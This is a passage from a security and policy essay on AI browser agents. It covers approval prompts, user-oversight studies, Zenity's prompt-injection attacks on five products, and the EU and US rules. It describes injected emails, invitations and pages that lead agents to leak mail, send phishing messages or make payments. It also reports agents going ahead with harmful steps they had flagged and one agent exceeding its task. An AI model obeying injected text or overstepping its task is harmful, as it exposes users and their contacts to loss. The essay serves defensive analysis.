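According to Parker, three situations trigger a confirmation in Chrome. Chrome asks the user before the agent opens a site on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banks and sites with medical information, and before the agent signs in with a stored password. Before a purchase, a message or another consequential action, the agent "will try to pause" and either ask permission or hand the step to the user.

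Microsoft's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025), which accompanied an experimental preview, describes when Edge asked the user before its agent continued. By default, the agent could open only sites on a list chosen by Microsoft, unless the user approved others. A stricter mode asked about every site. If a second model detected signs that the agent had drifted from its task, Edge asked whether to continue. In Microsoft's illustration, Wikipedia triggers this question, so harmless sites can evidently cause prompts too. Edge also asked when it detected a sensitive context, such as email, banking or health. The business version released in November 2026 may ask at different points.

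In the preview, the agent could not use saved passwords, download files, or grant a site permissions such as camera access, so Edge did not need to ask the user about these actions.

| Trigger | What decides | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome: sensitive site | Fixed list | Sites missing from the list |
| Chrome: stored password | Request to sign in | Accounts already signed in |
| Chrome: purchase, message or similar | Model's judgement | Actions the model thinks are harmless |
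| Edge preview: new site | List of approved sites | Harmful actions on approved sites |
| Edge preview: unrelated site | Second model | Harmful sites that seem relevant |
| Edge preview: sensitive context | Detection by a method Microsoft does not specify | Contexts that Edge fails to recognise |
| Claude in Chrome: manual mode | Site permissions, the approved plan and the type of action | Harmful steps within an approved plan |
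| Claude in Chrome: automatic mode | Mainly the model's review | Actions the review wrongly passes |

In both modes, Claude in Chrome is meant to ask before certain steps, such as downloads. On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated check would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic did not mention the Chrome extension, whose newer side panel already worked this way. Anthropic's published measurements in support of automatic checking apply only to Claude Code.

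### When the misled model decides whether to ask

If the model decides when to pause for the user's approval, this safeguard works only when the model recognises that its next action is consequential. A page that deceives the model about an action can therefore also stop it from asking. For example, a hostile page might present a payment as a routine identity check. If the agent believes this, it may make the payment without asking, because an identity check doesn't seem to need approval.

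A fixed rule applies regardless of what the model has concluded about the page. When the agent tries to open a listed bank's website, the browser's code compares the address with the list and shows the prompt.

Agents can also recognise a danger and still go ahead. *SEAM* (2026) asked models to judge the same screens that they met as agents. On harmful tasks where the model answered that the agent should stop, the agent still went ahead in 16% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark built mainly from prompt injections on real websites, also found that models can follow injections that they correctly identify when asked.

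These results favour a separate review over the agent's own decision to pause, even if both use the same model. Across all the harmful tasks in *SEAM*, the agents confirmed the harmful item in 18% to 79% of runs. As reviewers, the same models would have let through 3% to 38%. A vendor would also need to know how often such a reviewer interrupts harmless tasks.

Parker doesn't make clear whether Chrome's planning model or a separate classifier decides when to pause before a purchase or message. Berschadski later described Chrome as "the enforcement mechanism" that requires human approval before any high-stakes action. But if a model decides which actions are high-stakes, Chrome's code can enforce approval only for the actions the model identifies.

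Fixed rules also have gaps. A list of sensitive sites will probably omit many small pharmacies, and a prompt before the agent opens a bank's site does not tell the user what the agent will do there. A vendor could add rules triggered by events the browser's code can observe, such as the use of a card stored in the browser. Those rules would still miss a payment made with a card stored by the shop, so the vendor would need a model to judge the remaining cases.

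### Whether people catch bad actions

Security prompts had problems long before browser agents. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recounts findings that users of earlier permission systems overlook or misunderstand what they are granting, and that repeated privacy notices add up to a considerable burden.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and an earlier figure was 93%. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. A better test of their care is whether they refuse dangerous requests.

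Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers doing programming tasks. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automatic classifier blocked it in 937 cases (89%). People refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

People refused only six of the commands that the classifier allowed, so using both checks would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. The study has limits. Anthropic used it to justify dropping manual approval as the default, the testers had none of their own code at risk, and a programming command is harder to read than the amount of a payment.

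Yan's study is closer to everyday browsing. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount. Participants who had to approve every action refused those seven 59.6% of the time.

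Another group saw prompts for only the ten actions a model had selected, which included all seven. This group refused 53.9%. Halving the number of prompts therefore did not make people noticeably more selective.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. In both groups, more than four-fifths of people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. People still approved 32% of the other unrequested actions in the group that saw every prompt, and 40% in the group that saw ten. No real money or messages were involved, which may have made people less careful.

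Yan let a third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140. When prompted, they approved 66.8% of the actions that went too far. Yan did not assign everyone in this group at random, which makes the comparison less reliable, but it is clear that writing the rules did not make people strict about applying them.

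People also have trouble noticing that an attack has misled their agent. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised. With only a notice at the start, 8.6% noticed a risk, compared with 20.0% with a reminder that stayed on the screen and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the work.

The interrupting alert helped much more when the result was easy to check. It raised the share of people who noticed the attack from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in an email task. Some of those who missed the attack took the alert as a sign of safety and trusted the system more.

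Oversight has helped in some settings. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people did eight web tasks themselves and supervised recordings of OpenAI's earlier agent Operator doing eight others. Each site contained one of 16 dark patterns. Supervised agents avoided ten of these patterns more often than people working alone did, four equally often and two less often. They avoided harmful default settings 80.0% of the time, compared with 33.3% for people working alone.

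The result was partly due to Operator, which stopped to ask the user about those settings without being told to. The study also found that people focused on the agent's path and noticed less of the manipulation around it.

A better display may not make people more accurate at judging an agent's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, an agent that can use a browser. In one case, the agent's log listed three items added to a pizza order. The participant believed it, but the basket contained only two. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent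 was right.

### The daily number of approvals

People become less careful as they see more approval prompts. In the SPIDES experiment, Zverev and colleagues counted an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task for SPIDES and 0.22 for SOPGuard, each at its normal settings. Someone who completes ten tasks a day would give about 18 approvals with SPIDES and two with SOPGuard.

SOPGuard requests approval less often partly because it checks only transfers between websites, and it let through more than half of the attacks in the same benchmark. When Zverev and colleagues required every defence to give the same protection as SPIDES, SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard with every model and at every limit up to eight approvals per task.

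Answering eighteen prompts would take a user only around two and a half minutes a day, since the people in Yan's study who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each. Staying attentive is harder, particularly if nearly every request is legitimate.

Zverev and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating an ideal user, who approved every request on legitimate tasks and, during attacks, refused any request that the attacker had influenced. The test software identified those requests for the simulated user or had another model do so, but real users don't have this help.

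If a user instead gets 5% of approval decisions wrong, they will make about one wrong decision a day at 18.4 requests a day. Most of these errors would only block a legitimate step, because most requests are legitimate. But an error on a request produced by an attack would mean approving it.

The attack success rate would then rise from zero to 5% for attacks that need one approval. If a user faced 20 such attacks and each decision were independent, the chance of approving at least one would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If a million users each faced one, about 50,000 attacks would succeed. The formal guarantee would still hold, but it would not protect these users because it covers only actions taken without human approval.

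The user studies suggest that even 5% is optimistic. If people approved harmful requests as often as Yan's second group approved unrequested actions, 46.1% of these attacks would succeed, and at the approval rate of Anthropic's testers, 86.4% would. These figures are only illustrative, because neither study measured approvals in SPIDES, but they show why a vendor should report results with real users alongside any guarantee that depends on approval.

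### What a useful prompt must show

A prompt that asks the user to approve an action should describe the action's effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the prompt had shown a command without explaining what it would do. The equivalent in a browser would be asking the user to approve a click on "Continue" without telling them that it would send £140 to a particular account.

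The browser should take the amount and recipient from the form or network request, not from the agent's description. That description may be wrong because the agent was misled or because it made a mistake, as in the pizza order. The prompt should also appear in a part of the browser that neither the page nor the agent can change.

A prompt needs to name the recipient, as Yan's did, and also give the user a quick way to judge whether that recipient is the right one. For the electricity bill, a useful prompt might read: "Pay £140 to an account you have never paid before. The account number came from an email received today. Your last bill went to a different account." The user could spot the problem without searching through old bills. To produce this prompt, the browser would need to record where the account number came from, as information-flow control does.

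Some actions look harmless unless the approval prompt shows what led up to them. Saving a public profile is ordinary, for example, but not if the agent has just copied a private recovery address into it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) therefore proposes designing approvals around consequences. In this example, the prompt should show that saving the profile will make private text public.

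The answers a permission prompt offers also matter. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away. The researchers' system, ConLeash, offered narrower permissions and reused them for later actions within the same limits. People chose limited permissions in 46.3% of decisions, compared with 13.3% under the ordinary design, and the system could approve 41.9% of actions without asking again. A browser could offer to allow payments to one known supplier up to £150 a month, instead of allowing everything on the bank's site.

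Users may also read a plan more carefully than a request to approve a single click. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many probably reject a plan because they want the work done differently, not because it is unsafe, but they do seem to read it. A browser could ask the user to approve the sites, spending limit and recipients at the start, then interrupt only when the agent needs to go outside them. With fewer routine prompts, the user is more likely to read the prompt about the false account number.

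## Testing, disclosure and legal duties before and after release

Vendors and skilled outside testers can find out how often a browser's agent follows injected text and which of the announced safeguards are switched on, but a person who installs the browser cannot. The safety of these products therefore depends partly on what vendors must disclose.

### What a vendor would have to show

Before release, a vendor would need to state a threat model that specifies which attackers it has planned for, where their text might appear, and which losses the product should prevent. Without one, nobody can tell whether a later attack means the product failed to do what the vendor promised. The vendor would also need results from tests against attackers who adapt to the product's defenses, and an outside test of the complete product. Testing only the model would miss flaws in the software around it, such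 as those LayerX found in Claude in Chrome.

After release, the vendor would need to provide a channel for reports, release updates quickly, disclose incidents and be able to switch the agent off remotely. Users and business customers need to see the threat model, the attack success rates and the incidents. A regulator may also need details of unfixed attacks, which a vendor cannot safely publish.

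| Condition | Who meets it at least partly, and where this appears | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Google, in Parker's post; OpenAI, in its post on hardening Atlas | Neither post sets an acceptable level of remaining risk |
| Adaptive results | Anthropic and OpenAI, in model announcements and system cards | Google and Microsoft give no rate for their browsers |
| Outside test of the product | Perplexity, in a Trail of Bits report on Comet | Most commissioned tests cover the model, not the browser |
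| Channel for reports | Google, in its reward rules | The vendor decides which reports count |
| Fast updates | Google, in Parker's post | No deadline for a fix |
| Remote switch-off | Google, in Chromium's remotely adjustable settings | No stated rule for when to use it |
| Incident disclosure | OpenAI, in its notice to the Australian government | Notice came twelve weeks after the breach |

Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to test Comet before its launch. The firm reported in February 2026 that it had used injected text to extract private data from Gmail during those tests. Researchers not hired by any vendor ran most other outside tests of finished browsers, including the University of Washington's.

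The ability to switch an agent off remotely should be one of the easier conditions to meet. When the model runs on the vendor's servers, as it does for Chrome, the vendor can stop the agent by refusing its requests, without disabling the browser. This matters most when one attack works against every user, because retraining a model takes much longer than turning it off. Vendors have not published a commitment about when they would switch an agent off.

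Public incident records cannot replace vendor disclosure. The OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, concerns researchers' demonstrations but describes flaws that caused "significant harm" to users. Its summary is labelled "AI generated". A vendor's records could show whether anyone had used the same attacks against real users.

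### Google's tests and rewards

Google's automated testing of Chrome starts with attacks written by security researchers. Language models then produce variations, which the system places on hostile websites inside a sealed test environment. Parker explains that Google prioritizes attacks that could reach many people, such as through social media posts and advertisements, and attacks that could do lasting harm, such as by making payments or stealing login details. If an attack works on the released browser, Google can quickly deliver a fix through Chrome's automatic updates.

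These priorities make sense for a product with so many users, but they are Google's own. An attack that affects only a small pharmacy's customers may rank low on reach and still do them serious harm.

Google's reward programme also pays outsiders up to $20,000 for reporting serious vulnerabilities that breach the agent's security boundaries. The security firm Zenity received $1,000 for the flaws it reported in Chrome, according to SC Media. A criminal might make more by emptying one bank account, so rewards of this size probably attract researchers who already want to report what they find and are unlikely to persuade anyone else to do so.

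### Zenity's tests of five products

Zenity presented its attacks on August 5, 2026, at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas. It calls them "zero-click" because the victim does not have to click on anything malicious, but in several of them the user had first asked the agent to do something ordinary, such as summarize the inbox. The injected text was in emails, calendar invitations or social media comments.

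The outcomes below come mainly from Zenity's own summary, *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*. The responses come from that summary, SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* and SC Media.

| Product | What the attacks reached | How the vendor responded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | The user's Gmail and Google Drive; their Slack, X and Claude accounts | Classed the reports as "informative" |
| Comet | Files on the computer; the user's password manager; control of the computer | Blocked access to files, but Zenity got past the block twice |
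| ChatGPT Atlas | Phishing messages from the user's WhatsApp; an Amazon order charged to the user; a private code repository | Acknowledged the report |
| Chrome with Gemini | Deleted cloud servers; control of the computer | Patched every flaw Zenity reported |
| Edge with Copilot | A corrupted database; the user's browsing history | No separate account of Microsoft's reply |

Zenity reported its findings to Anthropic in December 2025 and January 2026, and to OpenAI in January. According to SecurityWeek, both sets of flaws remained unpatched when Zenity published them in August. OpenAI shut down Atlas four days after Zenity's presentation, under a plan it had already announced. CyberScoop reports that Zenity told Perplexity about the Comet flaws in 2025 and that a fix followed in February 2026.

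Google's record looks best, but the number of patches can be a misleading measure. Zenity writes that Perplexity's fixes blocked the exact routes Zenity had disclosed but did not change the underlying behaviour, and the same may be true of Google's patches. For Chrome, SC Media reports that the researchers could not get Gemini to interfere with the user's local files, whereas Zenity claims in its summary that they gained full control of the computer through a developer tool running on it. SC Media may have meant direct access to files, since someone who controls a computer can normally read what is on it.

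Perplexity had given Comet a deterministic safeguard, a fixed rule in code of the kind many researchers recommend, but Zenity still found requests that the rule did not recognise. Removing the agent's ability to open local files altogether would leave less for an attacker to bypass.

Zenity sells security tools for AI agents, so it profits from the view that vendors cannot fix these problems themselves. Its summary ends with an invitation to book a demonstration, and the company announced $125 million in new funding in the week of the presentation (Zenity, 2026). The attacks are harder to dismiss, because Zenity took over a computer through Comet in front of the Black Hat audience, and Google would have had little reason to patch flaws that did not exist. But the summary gives no attack success rates, so the tests show what an attacker could reach, not how often a typical attempt would succeed.

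### What counts as a vulnerability

In October 2025 LayerX disclosed an attack it called CometJacking, in which a link could cause Perplexity's Comet browser to send data from the user's connected services to an attacker. Nothing on the screen alerted the user. According to AI Central, Perplexity first classified the report as having no security impact.

Other vendors have declined reports on different grounds. OpenAI declined the University of Washington's findings because the researchers had not built a complete injection attack. Anthropic labelled Zenity's reports "informative", which in bug-reporting programmes usually means that a report is useful but does not call for a fix. According to CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*, some of the companies Zenity contacted argued that the behaviour was intended.

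Bargury (2026), Zenity's co-founder, agrees with part of that argument. His conference abstract, *PleaseFix*, lists the powers that vendors gave their agents and calls them "design choices, not vulnerabilities". A vendor can use nearly the same words to close a vulnerability report, but Bargury means them as a criticism. He argues that the vendors knowingly removed protections that browsers had taken decades to build.

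Vendors have fair reasons to be selective about which reports they treat as vulnerabilities. Security teams receive many reports that are duplicates, unclear or impossible to reproduce. Vendors have also acknowledged publicly that prompt injection will sometimes succeed, so if they counted every successful injection as a new vulnerability, engineers would learn little from the label about what to repair.

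Still, these disputes are a problem for any system in which vendors certify themselves. If a rule required browsers to have no known vulnerabilities at release, a vendor that had classed CometJacking as harmless could have honestly declared that its browser complied. So could a vendor that regarded sending a user's mail to a stranger as an unfortunate result of intended behaviour.

A definition based on outcomes would leave less room for this. The vendor's threat model could list results that must not occur, such as private mail reaching a site unrelated to the user's task. A researcher who produced that result would have found a breach, whether the cause was a coding error, a weakness in the model or a design decision. Google partly follows this approach, because its reward rules offer payment for breaches of stated boundaries. Someone other than the vendor would still have to settle disputes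 over whether a breach had occurred.

### What European law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024 as Regulation 2024/2847, covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Its Annex III lists "standalone and embedded browsers" among the important products of class I, which face stricter checks than ordinary software. Chrome, Edge and Comet fit this category. The annex does not list browser extensions, so an extension such as Claude in Chrome may fall under the lighter rules for ordinary software.

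The Act also covers processing on the maker's servers if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. A vendor therefore probably cannot avoid the Act by running the agent's model in the cloud.

Under the Act as adopted, reporting duties have applied since September 11, 2026, and they extend to products already on the market. A maker must report a vulnerability in its product once it learns that attackers are actively exploiting it. It must also report severe incidents that affect the product's security. The reports go to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, on a fixed timetable:

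1. An early warning is due within 24 hours of the maker becoming aware of the problem.
2. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours.
3. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month of the fuller notification for an incident.

The maker must also inform the users affected.

These duties have gaps for browser agents. The Act treats a vulnerability as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. A conference demonstration does not meet that test, so Zenity's findings alone would not have required a report even if the duty had applied in August. An agent that exceeds its task without an attacker, as OpenAI's agent did on the Medicare portal, might not require one either, because nobody has exploited the product and its own security may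 be intact.

The remaining duties start on December 11, 2027. A maker will then have to assess the product's security risks, ship it with secure default settings, provide security updates and run a channel for reports. The risk assessment resembles a threat model, but the maker need not publish it and instead keeps it in technical files that authorities can request. Products already on the market by then come under these requirements only if the maker later modifies them substantially.

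The maker will also have to release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, so the dispute over what counts as a vulnerability matters here too. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. This definition does not depend on the maker's intent, and a tendency to follow injected instructions seems to meet it. If authorities read the requirement strictly, they could bar every browser agent, since vendors themselves say that injection may never be fully solved. But the Act ties its requirements to the maker's risk assessment, which leaves room for a more lenient reading. Authorities will have to decide how much remaining weakness is acceptable.

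Before release, the maker of a class I product may assess it itself if it fully follows a European standard that the Commission has recognised for this purpose. Otherwise, it needs an independent assessor. ETSI, a European standards body, has been drafting such a standard for browsers. If the final version includes little about agents, a vendor could follow it fully and certify its own browser without showing anyone how the agent behaves under attack.

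The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, adds duties that mainly concern the model. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them against attacks, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Perplexity has offered models from Google and Anthropic in its Comet browser. In those cases, Google or Anthropic tests the model, and Perplexity connects it to the user's mailbox.

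The AI Act sets much stricter requirements, including resistance to attack, for systems it classes as high-risk. It classifies systems mainly by intended use, and its list of high-risk uses includes selecting job applicants and deciding who receives public benefits. General shopping and booking is not on the list, even though an agent built for it may be able to reach a bank account.

### American guidance, and the lack of a release condition

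In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance for companies. Its AI centre, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined injection in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025). The centre and a team from the UK's AI institute attacked an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo's simulated tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. Trying each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

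The method still applies, although the model is old. A vendor that had tested only the existing attacks would have reported about one-seventh of the success rate that a determined attacker could achieve.

In January 2026, CAISI asked companies and researchers for evidence on how to secure agents, and the following month it announced an initiative on agent standards. NIST's cybersecurity centre also published a concept paper on how agents should identify themselves and prove what they are authorised to do. This work does not oblige vendors to do anything, though it could eventually give customers requirements to include in contracts.

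No US federal law requires a vendor to pass a security test before releasing a browser agent. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will set conditions for release from December 2027, but it does not cap the attack success rate or require adaptive testing of the agent. Today, vendors in both places can decide for themselves whether their agents are safe enough to release.

Courts can act afterwards. The users who sued Perplexity in November 2026 over Comet's browsing-history setting want an order to stop the alleged collection and damages, including $5,000 per violation under a California privacy law, according to IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits*. The court has not ruled yet. Lawsuits like this may make vendors more careful, but users have to discover a problem before they can sue, and they often cannot see what an agent has done.

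### Agents that do not identify themselves

Some safeguards depend on the website detecting that it is dealing with an agent. A bank could, for example, require a fresh login before accepting a payment from an agent. But requests from an agent in the user's own browser normally look like the user's, so the bank has no reason to treat them differently.

The main legal dispute about agents identifying themselves to websites is between Amazon and Perplexity. Browsers send websites a line of text called a user-agent string, which names the browser and could also reveal that an agent is active. Perplexity chose not to reveal agent activity this way in its Comet browser. Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's agents were not welcome in the store, and Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law. A district judge barred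 Comet's agent from the store in March 2026.

The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted that ban on August 4. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, reasoned that it is the user who accesses Amazon's computers, using the agent as a tool. Comet sends Perplexity screenshots of the page and receives instructions, but on the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. Smith also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

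Amazon had also argued that Comet created security risks, but Smith found the evidence weak. Perplexity argued that Amazon's expert had been unable to reproduce the risks fully, and only one of the expert's examples involved a shopping site, which was not Amazon. The next day, Zenity presented its attack on Atlas, in which the agent got Amazon's shopping assistant to place an order for the attacker. That attack did not involve Comet, so it would not have proved Amazon's case, but it makes the general risk seem less remote.

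The narrow ruling leaves Amazon free to control access through its terms of service and does not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for its agent's actions in other ways. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises companies that make agents to avoid direct connections between their own servers and other companies' websites.

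That advice could make agents less safe because it favours local browsers over remote ones. With a remote browser, the vendor's servers contact websites directly, but the agent starts without the user's logins. A vendor that wants to reduce its legal risk under this ruling therefore has a reason to choose a local browser, where a successful injection can give an attacker access to more.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. The August ruling depended on the facts presented at the time, so it may not protect Perplexity if Amazon can show that the company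 controls the agent more directly than the appeals court believed.

On November 20, the district judge suggested that at least one of Amazon's claims, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). The latest ruling, reported on December 1, removed parts of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about Comet's agent on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). No court has yet decided whether an agent must identify itself.

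On September 20, Amazon also began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods, which it keeps in secure storage. Amazon argues that shopping agents should work openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants.

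Amazon has a commercial interest in that principle, since it sells its own AI shopping tools. Perplexity called the lawsuit a "bald attempt" to block Comet because agents do not see Amazon's advertisements, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. A website that can recognise agents can protect its customers from misdirected ones, but it can also shut out competitors. Vendors have a reason to hide their agents as long as identifying them may lead to a block.

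A user-agent string is also easy to fake. Web Bot Auth, a proposal that a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force took up in 2025, would give websites better evidence by using cryptographic signatures:

1. The company that runs an agent publishes a public key on its own website.
2. The agent's software signs each request with the matching private key.
3. The receiving website fetches the public key and checks the signature.
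4. The website then decides whether to accept, limit or refuse the request.

The working group's specifications were still drafts in early 2026, but OpenAI had already begun signing requests from its earlier ChatGPT agent, which used a remote browser. Signing requests from a local browser is harder, because a private key stored on millions of personal computers will soon leak. The vendor would have to sign requests on its own servers or give each browser a short-lived key.

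A valid signature shows which company's agent sent a request, but not whether the user wanted it. If a false invoice leads the agent to pay a fraudster, the payment request will have a valid signature. The bank could still use the signature as a reason to ask the user directly whether they want to make the payment.

### Binding conditions or staged release

Vendors have generally released browser agents in stages. Google started with subscribers to its more expensive plans, and Anthropic began testing Claude in Chrome with 1,000 users a year before its general release.

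The best argument for this approach is that nobody can design good limits without watching people use the product. Parker writes that it is hard to get the balance right on the first attempt without seeing how users' tasks interact with the safeguards. This is why Google first shipped a simpler version of Agent Origin Sets. A legal requirement for the full design might have delayed the product or fixed in place a version that interrupted people too often. Vendors would also train for a required test, as they would for any fixed list of attacks.

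But a vendor learns less from a trial about attacks than about ordinary mistakes. Suppose 10,000 people each have the agent open 1,000 pages, and one page in 10,000 is hostile. The agent would open 1,000 hostile pages. If the vendor detected no successful attacks, it could conclude with 95% confidence that the attack success rate was below about 0.3%, provided the attempts were independent and it would have detected every success. If it would detect only one success in ten, that upper limit would rise to about 3%.

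It is realistic to assume that few attacks will be detected. An attack can leave the user's task intact, and OpenAI did not notice until August what its own agent had done on the Medicare portal in June. Attackers also have little reason to study a product during a trial with only 10,000 users. They will put in the effort after the trial, once the product has millions of users.

A trial also helps only if the vendor acts on what it learns. Anthropic had Zenity's first reports by December 2025, while Claude in Chrome was still in testing. According to SecurityWeek, the attacks still worked in early August. Claude in Chrome went into general release three weeks after Zenity published the attacks, and it is unclear whether Anthropic had dealt with them by then. The company may have judged the remaining risk acceptable, but it would have been judging its own product while rivals were releasing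 theirs.

Some of the people at risk never agreed to the trial. When Zenity's attack led Atlas to send phishing messages over WhatsApp, the messages would have gone to the user's contacts, who might never have heard of Atlas. A user who accepts the danger for the sake of convenience cannot accept it on their contacts' behalf. This lack of consent is a strong reason for a binding rule, and product warnings do not address it.

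Regulators would struggle to set a maximum attack success rate in a binding rule, because an agent with a rate of 1% on one test may be safer than an agent with 0.1% on another, and the rate can change with the next model. They could more easily require a vendor to show that certain outcomes, such as a payment to a new recipient, are impossible without the user's approval. An outside tester can check this by assuming that an attacker controls the model, and the result should hold until the code around the model changes.

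Release stages could depend on what the agent can do as well as how many people have it. An agent that reads public pages while signed out could reach everyone early, because its mistakes do little harm. Permission to read mail, send messages and spend money could come later, with an outside check before each step. The vendor would still learn from real use, but it would no longer be the only judge of whether the agent was ready for each new permission.
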